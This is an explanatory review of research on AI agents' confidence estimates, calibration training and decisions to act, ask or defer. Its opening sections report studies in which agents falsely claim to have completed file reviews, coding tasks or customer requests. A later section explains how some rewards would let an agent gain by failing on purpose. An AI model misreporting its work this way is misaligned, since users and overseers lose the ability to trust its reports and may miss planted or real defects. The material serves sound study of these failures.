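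Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured misreporting of this kind. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. The models could process all the text in the files at once. The researchers compared each agent's report with the record of what it had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

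The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, it disclosed the gap in only about a fifth, explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8%, and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user in one of the last two ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of these defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that further checking was necessary.

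These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. Their method also doesn't measure intent. An agent may have lost track of what it had read, or its training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

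AI companies have begun to track the problem in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behaviour in coding. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

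Results from everyday coding work are less extreme. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A report can contain a wrong detail about work that succeeded, so 37% is not the share of tasks that failed.

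The researchers also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the developer's request was still unfinished. Passing the tests didn't show that the changes had reached the right place. Sorting out a false claim typically took three more messages from the user.

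Customer-service agents make similar claims about refunds and bookings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations from eight model families, 1,730 of which failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent told the customer it had done what they asked. In 44% it admitted it hadn't, and the rest were unclear. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This count can include honest errors, since an agent may have misread the result of an action.

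False claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail conversations but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only setting that allowed them, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

Another language model is often a poor check on these claims. Advani had five models read the conversations and judge whether the agent had succeeded. None separated false claims from real successes with an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the task's full requirements. Confident closing words made the judges more likely to believe the agent, whether or not it had succeeded. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks, but did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

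A language model finds more false or unsupported claims in a report when it has to check each claim against the record. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that does this, using GPT-6 Astra and their list of common misreports. It caught 87% of such claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model caught 60% when given only a general request to find them. The detector addresses misreporting more than honest error, because a report can match the record while the patch contains a bug nobody has noticed.

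### Adding the outcome to the agent's record

Once someone has verified the result, the agent can use it to estimate its chances on the next task. One standard formula estimates the chance of success as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of verified tasks and s is the number that succeeded. An agent with no record starts at 50%. One success raises this to 67%, because the agent has little else to go on. After 35 successes in 100 tasks the estimate is 35.3%, and another success raises it only to 35.9%. The formula treats all tasks as equally relevant, so it works best with a separate record for each kind of task.

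The record is useful only if it contains actual outcomes. If GPT-5.2-Codex's reviewers had filled it in with their own estimates, it would have shown about 73 successes in 100 tasks instead of 35. More such reviews would have made the wrong figure look better supported. The record will also understate the agent's success rate if people check only the work that looks doubtful.

The agent can also store its estimate for each task alongside the verified outcome. Suppose it gave 50 patches about a 90% chance of working, and 20 of them worked. The next time it gives a similar patch 90%, the engineer should treat the chance as about 40%.

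## Training an agent to predict its own outcome

Instead of correcting an agent's estimates afterwards, developers can train the agent to state more accurate ones in the first place.

### Why rewarding success doesn't improve confidence

Many language models learn to act through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The score is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the model also states a confidence, that number doesn't affect its score, so training doesn't teach it to state a lower one when a task looks hard. A wrong answer also scores no lower than admitting ignorance, so training encourages guessing.

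In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on questions that require linking several facts. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to be sure of an answer. Training raised accuracy from 40% to 63%, but the trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would have had if it had always stated 100%. On six other sets of questions, training raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

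### A reward for stating the true chance

Suppose the agent states a confidence c, and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A reward based on the Brier score is

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² otherwise. The average is

E[r] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Changing c affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. If the true chance is 30%, the agent earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, 0.54 by stating 80% and 0.70 by stating 0%. The agent doesn't need to be told the true chance, because over many attempts it earns the most by stating the confidence closest to that chance.

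Other penalties that look reasonable don't have this property. Suppose the reward were 1 − |c − Y| and the agent's true chance of success were 30%. Stating 30% would earn 0.58 on average, while stating 0% would earn 0.70. The agent would learn to state 0% on every task where its chance of success is below 50%. So this reward, unlike the Brier reward, isn't a proper scoring rule.

If only the prediction were rewarded, an agent could earn more by failing on purpose and predicting failure than by attempting a hard task, because the average penalty for an accurate prediction, p(1 − p), is largest at even odds. Damani and colleagues therefore add the prediction reward to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), uses Y − (c − Y)². This averages p² when the model states its true chance of success, so answers that are more likely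 to be correct earn more on average.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The agent would get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

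RLCR reduced ECE on the linked-fact questions from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62%. The reward mattered more than instructions to reason about uncertainty. Those instructions lowered the conventionally trained model's ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without such reasoning. On the other six question sets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which is less than half the conventionally trained model's but still large.

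The proof that p² rewards better answers applies to the best strategy, which training may not find. When the chance of a right answer is low, p² is nearly flat. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to p², while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The reward that Xuan and colleagues designed for agents that use tools avoids this flat stretch, because any right answer earns more than any wrong one.

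Training can also leave stated confidence unchanged. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with an RLCR-style reward. After 437 training steps, average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. Another possible reason is that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model almost never writes "30%", training can rarely reinforce that answer, even when it would earn a higher reward.

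RLCR also needs an answer to grade. An agent on step 5 of 30 hasn't produced one, and it may be impossible to say whether its latest action was correct.

### The final outcome as the label for every step

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP avoids this problem by scoring the agent's confidence at every step against the outcome of the whole attempt.

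1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step it writes an action, then its confidence from 0 to 100 that the whole attempt will succeed.
2. When an attempt ends, the simulator reports success or failure, and every step of the attempt gets that result as its label. The first step of a failed attempt is labelled 0 even if the action was sensible.
3. Each step earns the Brier reward for its confidence, plus a small reward for writing the number in the right format.
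4. The training algorithm compares each attempt's outcome, and each step's reward, with the averages for the six attempts. It makes above-average behaviour more likely.

Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. In a failed attempt, a step with 80% confidence earns 0.36 and a step with 20% earns 0.96. In a successful attempt, these rewards are reversed. At the first step, where all six attempts look alike, stating about 33% earns the most on average. At later steps, the agent can earn more by raising or lowering its confidence as the attempt unfolds. The labels require no extra attempts, because the algorithm already runs several at each task to train the agent's actions.

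An optional term, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), adds the most reward when confidence is 50% and none when it is 0% or 100%. Hathidara included it to stop the agent from settling on one extreme. But the combined reward is no longer proper, because the stated confidence that earns the highest expected reward shifts from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. An agent with no chance of success does best by stating 14%, and one that is certain to succeed does best by stating 86%. An alternative version rewards confidence that differs from the average for the six attempts.

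### Results on recorded attempts

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recordings of its own earlier attempts, which takes less compute than running the agent live. The recordings came from ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives results on new recordings. The last column is the AUROC of a formula that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output, not its stated confidence.

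| Environment | AUROC before and after training | Success among the most confident tenth of steps, relative to the average | AUROC of step number and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52, 0.68 | 1.6 times, 4.3 times | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58, 0.72 | 1.6 times, 4.4 times | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46, 0.85 | 1.1 times, 4.4 times | 0.80 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, the formula beat the trained confidence because failing attempts tend to run longer. But training did add information beyond the step number and length. After Hathidara statistically removed whatever those two could predict, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained model.

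The figures from before training make the improvement look larger than it was. The untrained model often left out its confidence, and Hathidara counted each missing value as 50%. On the steps where the model stated a number, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. For WebShop, the recordings used for testing contained only about 20 successful steps, so the 0.85 figure is uncertain.

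Before training, the model's *token entropy* also predicted success. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next words, and it is low when the model strongly favours a few of them. In ALFWorld, low entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74, better than the confidence that training later produced. Training made the model favour a few words almost everywhere, and in TextWorld and WebShop entropy then predicted success worse than chance. Anyone who already relies on token entropy would have to check it again after this kind of training.

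The exact form of the calibration reward made little difference to how well the estimates ranked successes above failures. On WebShop, training with six different forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without a calibration reward. The absolute-error reward, which isn't a proper scoring rule, reached 0.84, but it could still be unsafe to use because AUROC doesn't detect estimates that are too extreme.

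### Calibration in the live agent

Hathidara then trained the agent live in ALFWorld, in 120 rounds of four tasks, using four versions of the calibration reward. A control agent was rewarded only for success and for writing its confidence in the right format. None of the rewards noticeably changed the agents' success rate, which was 19% to 20% on new tasks.

Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the control stayed at 0.43. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. A fifth of attempts succeeded, but these were much shorter than the failed ones, so they contained only about 5% of the steps. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to that 5%.

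The Brier scores suggest that the agents learned little about the average step beyond how rarely steps belong to successful attempts. The four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, down from 0.25. Depending on the agent, 4.6% to 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and predicting that share at every step would also score between 0.044 and 0.054.

Some of the remaining calibration error may come from the optional term. With a true average of 5.7%, combining the Brier reward with this term should raise average confidence to about 18%. The agent trained this way averaged 16% confidence and had an ECE of 0.12. The two versions that reward differences from the group average had lower average confidence and ECEs of about 0.05.

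The early estimates were more useful. Hathidara took the first three steps of every attempt and selected the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence. Before training, 49% of these steps led to success. After training, 56% to 66% did, compared with 47% for the control.

### Easy tasks, good attempts and late steps

A step from a successful attempt can have higher confidence than a step from a failed one for three reasons. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the step may come at a point that reveals more about the outcome, such as near the end of the episode. Only the second reason lets a supervisor tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but an ordinary AUROC combines all three.

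Hathidara separates them by restricting which steps to compare. Replacing each confidence with the average for its task leaves only differences between tasks. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes differences in difficulty. Comparing those attempts at the same step number also removes the effect of how far along the attempt is. The table gives the results for ALFWorld, with the range across the four trained agents.

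| Steps compared | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Any success with any failure, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Task averages, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Attempts at the same task and the same step number, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

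Step number alone can't explain the gains in the first two rows, because its AUROC is about 0.5 over the first three steps and exactly 0.5 at the first step. Over all steps, step number alone had a higher AUROC than every trained agent.

Training mainly taught the agent to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In a separate check with no randomness in its choice of words, the untrained agent put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. It could rank tasks well by how likely it was to succeed only after seeing the result of its first action, whereas the trained agents could do so at the first step.

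The four agents didn't get reliably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one. Hathidara's main test, chosen before the experiment, compared attempts at the same task over the first three steps, and none of the agents passed it. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both a success and a failure before and after training, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

The result in TextWorld was more encouraging but is hard to interpret. On the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, the trained agent's AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. But across all usable tasks it was only 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.52 for the control. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the calibration reward, because the agent had also begun to state its confidence more often.

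### Whether the record contains more than the agent uses

An agent might fail to recognise a bad attempt because the attempt contains no sign of the outcome yet. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) looked for such signs using simple classifiers separate from the agent. They ran three models 50 times on each task, kept the tasks that had both successes and failures, and turned every action and response from the environment into a list of numbers. Classifiers trained on about 33 labelled attempts at a task predicted the outcomes of the remaining attempts. The best classifier for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95.

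So the record of an attempt can contain strong evidence about its outcome, even when compared only with other attempts at the same task. But these classifiers read complete attempts, and the last few actions may reveal the result. Gill and colleagues also trained a model to predict outcomes partway through and to make no prediction when its confidence was low. On simulated customer-service tasks, it made a confident prediction before the end in 45% of attempts and was right 84% of the time. On simulated medical consultations, its early predictions were near chance.

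This approach needs labelled attempts at the same task, which a developer has during training but an engineer with a new bug doesn't. Still, it shows that the result on ALFWorld is not necessarily a general limit.

In other tasks the outcome may not be settled until late. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. None had been specially trained to predict its own outcome. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the last step.

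Li and colleagues found that agents often abandon one line of search for another, averaging 8.5 switches per attempt on the hardest browsing questions. An agent's confidence in a line it later abandons is a poor guide to whether its final answer will be right. Before the last switch, confidence was only weakly correlated with being right (below 0.15), but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would have to report middling confidence while searching, so training could make agents' early estimates better calibrated without making them much more informative.

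### Scoring an estimate that changes

A correct running estimate equals the chance of success given everything that has happened so far. It can go up after a useful discovery and down after a mistake. Researchers often reduce all the estimates from an attempt to one number, such as their average, and score that. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, ICML 2026) shows that this method can give good scores to estimates that are wrong as probabilities.

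Their longer paper, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), includes an example with two steps. The chance of success is 50% at the first step, then rises to 70% or falls to 30% at the second, equally often. One agent states these exact chances. Another also starts at 50% but then exaggerates, stating 90% when the true chance is 70% and 10% when it is 30%. The table shows the calculation of their scores.

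| Agent | AUROC of the average | ECE of the average | Brier score of the average | Brier score of each step, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 50%, then 70% or 30% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Exaggerating: 50%, then 90% or 10% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The accurate agent's estimates average 60% on attempts that succeed 70% of the time, so it looks underconfident on average. The exaggerating agent's estimates average exactly 70%. The exaggerating agent does as well or better on the first three scores, and the accurate agent is ahead only in the last column. Yet a supervisor who saw the exaggerating agent's estimate of 10% might abandon an attempt that has a 30% chance of success.

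Other summaries have similar faults. If researchers score only the lowest estimate, an agent can start every attempt at 100% without penalty. If they score only the last one, the earlier estimates can all be wrong without affecting the score.

The remedy is to score each step's estimate against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule, then add the scores using weights chosen in advance. Raghu and colleagues prove that an agent gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability of success at every step. Hathidara's reward has this form apart from the optional term. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) defines a similar "sequential Brier score" for robots controlled by models that take images and text as input.

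This difference appears in Raghu and colleagues' data on 201 customer-service attempts by Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model whose estimates of success were nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%. Correcting these estimates with Platt scaling changed AUROC by only 0.01 but greatly improved a step-by-step logarithmic score. Some of that improvement is due to the choice of score, because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the estimate for a failed attempt approaches 100%. Even after the correction, the estimates were barely better than always guessing the base rate.

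Researchers who score only finished attempts leave out the cases where the agent is most likely to be struggling. In WebShop, 145 of 308 usable attempts reached the step limit before the outcome was known. These were three times as long as the finished attempts, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Raghu and colleagues' method can include unfinished attempts, but it assumes that the cut-off had nothing to do with how the attempt was going. This assumption holds for a fixed step limit, but not if a monitor stops attempts because they look bad.

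### What is untested on leading models

None of these training experiments used a current leading model. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, and Hathidara's largest had 14 billion. In ALFWorld, the AUROC of Hathidara's 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. Hathidara ran each version of the live training only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. Live training in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in under 2% of attempts.

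It is also unknown whether the method works on long software repairs. The ALFWorld attempts lasted at most 30 short steps, and a full training run needed 2,880 attempts. If each attempt took 15 minutes, roughly as long as in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiments, a run would take 720 hours of agent time. A large AI company could manage that, since it could run attempts in parallel and may already be collecting them to train its coding agents.

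Reliable labels may be harder to get. A household simulator can reliably check whether a mug is in the cupboard, but a coding benchmark's tests are sometimes wrong. An agent trained on those test results would learn to predict whether its code will pass, so its confidence would be misplaced when the tests accept incorrect code or reject correct code.

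## Deciding when to proceed, ask or hand over

A 40% chance of success may be good enough for one task and far too low for another. Whether the agent should act depends on what it gains by succeeding, what it loses by failing, and what happens if it leaves the task alone.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that a success gains G, a failure loses L and *deferral* costs c. Deferral means declining to act alone, whether by stopping, asking a question or passing the decision to someone else. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average and deferring is worth −c. The agent should therefore act when

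pG − (1 − p)L ≥ −c

which rearranges to

p ≥ (L − c) / (G + L)

If G and L are both 1 and deferring loses nothing, the threshold is 50%. If a failure loses nine times as much as a success gains (G = 1, L = 9), the threshold rises to 90%. The threshold for McGinley and Ahmed's delivery truck, which lost 0.25 by staying at home, was 37.5%.

The net loss from deferring, c, can also be negative. If a person could take over the task and produce a net gain of 0.5, then c is −0.5. With even stakes, where success gains 1 and failure loses 1, the agent should then act alone only if its chance of success is at least 75%.

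Overconfidence does harm when it puts an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold for proceeding. Kaddour and colleagues' GPT reviewers gave patches an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. Suppose a success gains one point and a failure loses one. An agent that predicted 73% for every task would accept them all and lose an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 points per task, while an agent that predicted 35% would decline them all and lose nothing. If a failure lost nine points instead, the threshold would be 90%, so both agents would decline every task and the overconfidence would do no harm.

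The threshold alone doesn't determine whether an agent should ask a question, because the answer may change its chance of success. If the answer would raise that chance from p to p′, asking first is worth (p′ − p)(G + L) more than acting immediately, minus the penalty for asking. If G and L are both 1, an agent with a 70% chance is above the threshold, but it should still ask if the answer would raise its chance to 90% and the penalty is less than 0.4. If the task is too hard for the agent whatever the answer, the agent should hand it over.

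An irreversible action needs its own confidence threshold, however likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose a coding agent has a 95% chance of fixing a bug, and is about to delete a folder that looks unused. If deleting an unused folder gains 1 point and deleting a needed one loses 999 points, the agent should be at least 99.9% sure that nobody needs the folder before deleting it.

Asking before every irreversible action might not cause many interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions and saw each one in isolation. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

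### How the decision changes as work proceeds

If an agent estimates before starting a task that it is unlikely to succeed, it can decline the task, or a supervisor can reassign the task to a person or a more capable agent.

During the task, the agent can pause to ask a question or make a new plan. If it is deciding whether to continue, it should ignore the effort it has already spent and count only the remaining effort, r. The threshold becomes

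p ≥ (L + r − c) / (G + L)

A chance of success too low to justify starting a job can be high enough to justify finishing it, because less effort remains. Suppose a successful repair is worth 1, a failed one does no harm because tests will catch it, and stopping has no penalty. If the whole job takes effort worth 0.4, the agent needs at least a 40% chance of success to start. Once only 0.1 of that effort remains, a 10% chance is enough to continue.

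After the task, the choice is whether to use the work immediately or send it for review. If the work has probability p of being right and an undetected failure costs L, a review that catches every failure saves (1 − p)L on average. A review that costs v is therefore worthwhile when p is below 1 − v/L. If a review costs 0.5 and an undetected failure costs 9, it is worth reviewing any work with less than about a 94% chance of being right. If an undetected failure costs only 1, the threshold falls to 50%. Real reviewers miss some failures, which makes a review worth less.

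### Offering language models paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether language models turn down work that they would fail. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each to write a short Python function. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

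The researchers chose the tasks so that every model could do half of them. They used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, adjusting the selection slightly for two models released later. The 512 trials covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would make no profit on average, while one with perfect foresight would make $0.50 per contract.

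GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only slight gains in AUROC.

Declining more often can raise profit even if the model gets no better at telling which tasks it can do. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the tasks it can do and 90% of those it can't, and earns an average of 2.5 cents per contract. With a stricter cut-off and the same ranking of tasks, it might accept 70% and 30% respectively, and earn 20 cents.

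All the models were still overconfident after nine contracts. Their average estimates stayed above 50%, although they could do only half of the tasks. But they acted on these estimates fairly consistently. For each model and level of profit, a single cut-off in the estimates correctly predicted most of the decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the estimates, but poor because the estimates were too high.

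The evidence that the models chose rationally is that their cut-offs were consistent. Barkan and colleagues also checked that each model's choices fitted a utility function that rises with profit, but the models could not have failed this check, because any set of cut-offs between 0% and 100% produces such a function. A consistent cut-off is weaker evidence of rationality in a model that accepts almost everything, because almost any low cut-off would fit its decisions.

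The models were risk-averse, with cut-offs generally above the 50% that would maximise profit. A model that requires a 70% chance of success values a dollar it might win at only 43% of a dollar it might lose. This caution partly made up for the models' overconfidence. It may have come from the instructions, which told the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence.

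### Attempting only the surest tasks

*Selective execution* means letting an agent act only when its confidence is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off usually lowers the error rate but leaves more tasks undone. A *risk–coverage curve* shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate among attempted tasks (risk) against the share of tasks attempted (coverage).

Suppose an agent ranks ten tasks by how confident it is of success, highest first, and would fail only the third, seventh, eighth and tenth. The table shows three points on the agent's curve and the total gain or loss at two levels of stakes.

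| Tasks attempted | Error rate | Total if a failure costs 1 | Total if a failure costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Top 6 | 17% | 4 | −4 |
| All 10 | 40% | 2 | −30 |

The agent does best by attempting six tasks when a failure loses as much as a success gains, but it should stop after two when a failure loses nine times as much.

Mehta accepted an answer only when three runs agreed. For three of the models, this rule lowered the error rate but left roughly 40% of the questions unanswered.

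The curve depends only on how the agent ranks its tasks, so correcting the agent's calibration doesn't change the curve. But the correction helps a user choose the right point on it, because a cut-off of 90% then corresponds to an actual 90% chance of success.

### Robots that ask for help

A risk–coverage curve does not show what happens to the tasks the agent declines. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method in which a robot that is unsure asks a person to choose, so the task can still go ahead.

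In an example of KnowNo, a user tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo discards those below a cut-off. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

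The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Suppose the user will accept a 15% error rate and has 99 example scenarios with known right answers.

1. The model gives a probability to every option in each example.
2. The researchers rank the examples by the probability that the model gave to the right option.
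3. The 85th highest of these probabilities becomes the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.08.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.08.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right option therefore has at least an 85% chance of being kept. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will leave more options, so the robot will have to ask more often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues rank each example by the lowest probability the model gave a right option at any step.

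The guarantee is an average over all scenarios. If one scenario in ten were rare, a robot could choose correctly in 90% of common scenarios and only 40% of rare ones and still reach 85% overall. The guarantee also treats all errors alike, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as picking up the wrong fruit.

Ren and colleagues needed three further assumptions to get from a right choice to a completed task: the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, the person answers faithfully, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In their kitchen trials, where the target was 85%, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because it sometimes failed to grasp an object, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

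In another experiment, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to preferences it had only partial information about. It completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tried to reduce the number of questions a model asks by taking conformal prediction into account during training. The training penalises the model when conformal prediction keeps a wrong option along with the right one. The tests used a small model, Gemma3-1B, on navigation and object-moving tasks in a simulated grid. Before this training, the model needed help at every step.

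| Target share of correct plans | Steps needing help, ordinary training | Steps needing help, CoFineLLM | Missions planned without any help, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

With stricter targets, the model needed more help and the training made less difference. At least 97% of the plans were correct, which exceeded every target, so the model requested help more often than the guarantee required.

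The assumption that new scenarios resemble the examples is hard to satisfy outside a laboratory. *INSIGHT* (2025), which compares ways for robots to decide when to ask for help, notes that the guarantee formally holds only if the data for training, calibration and testing come from the same distribution. When Wang and colleagues tested their model on unfamiliar objects, 98% of the plans were still correct. But the new grid was smaller than the old one, so the result doesn't show how well the model would plan in a harder setting.

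Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot samples ten possible sequences of movements and predicts the result of each. A model that takes images and text then describes the results in words and compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction again decides which options remain:

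- if only one result remains, the robot carries out that movement
- if several options remain, it asks the user a question
- if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm, and learns from the correction.

Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If the robot doesn't know whether the user is left-handed, asking will help. If the user is left-handed but all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, the robot needs a demonstration. This seems similar to how FaMSeC separates alignment with user intent from expected outcome, because the two call for different kinds of help.

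When the robot had to put a cup in a bin, people intervened in 6% of steps on average, counting each question as one step. The rate was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control software disagreed. The guarantee still depends on the descriptions matching what the movements would do.

### Using doubt to trigger reflection

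A low estimate can also make an agent think again before it involves a person. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual-process" method for this that requires no training. At every step, the agent writes an action, its confidence in that action and an explanation of its doubts. It keeps the confidence and explanation in memory, where they can make its later steps more cautious.

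If the confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent reflects on its doubts and produces three new proposals. It then gives each proposed action a score,

S(a) = (1/3) · Σ confidence of the proposals that chose a

and takes the action with the highest score. If two proposals are to open the fridge, with confidence 0.7 and 0.8, and one is to open a drawer, with confidence 0.95, the fridge wins by 0.50 to 0.32. An agent that normally sees only its last five steps can also reload the full history and reflect again if the best score is still too low.

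The table shows the success rates on 140 simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and 140 simulated shopping tasks (WebShop).

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Majority vote of six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts kept in memory, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection, doubts not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Dual process | 74.3% | 42.9% |

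Most of the improvement came from reflection. Adding memory to reflection solved only about two more household tasks, which could easily be chance. The full method solved 20 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, but failed five that the ordinary agent had solved. In one of the failures, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but during reflection it raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil. It then went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

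Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in failed attempts than in successful ones, for example from 0.5 to 0.9, because the agent had found a plausible but wrong answer to its doubts. They call this "delusional confirmation". Confidence after reflection is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to involve a person, since the agent may have dismissed a justified doubt.

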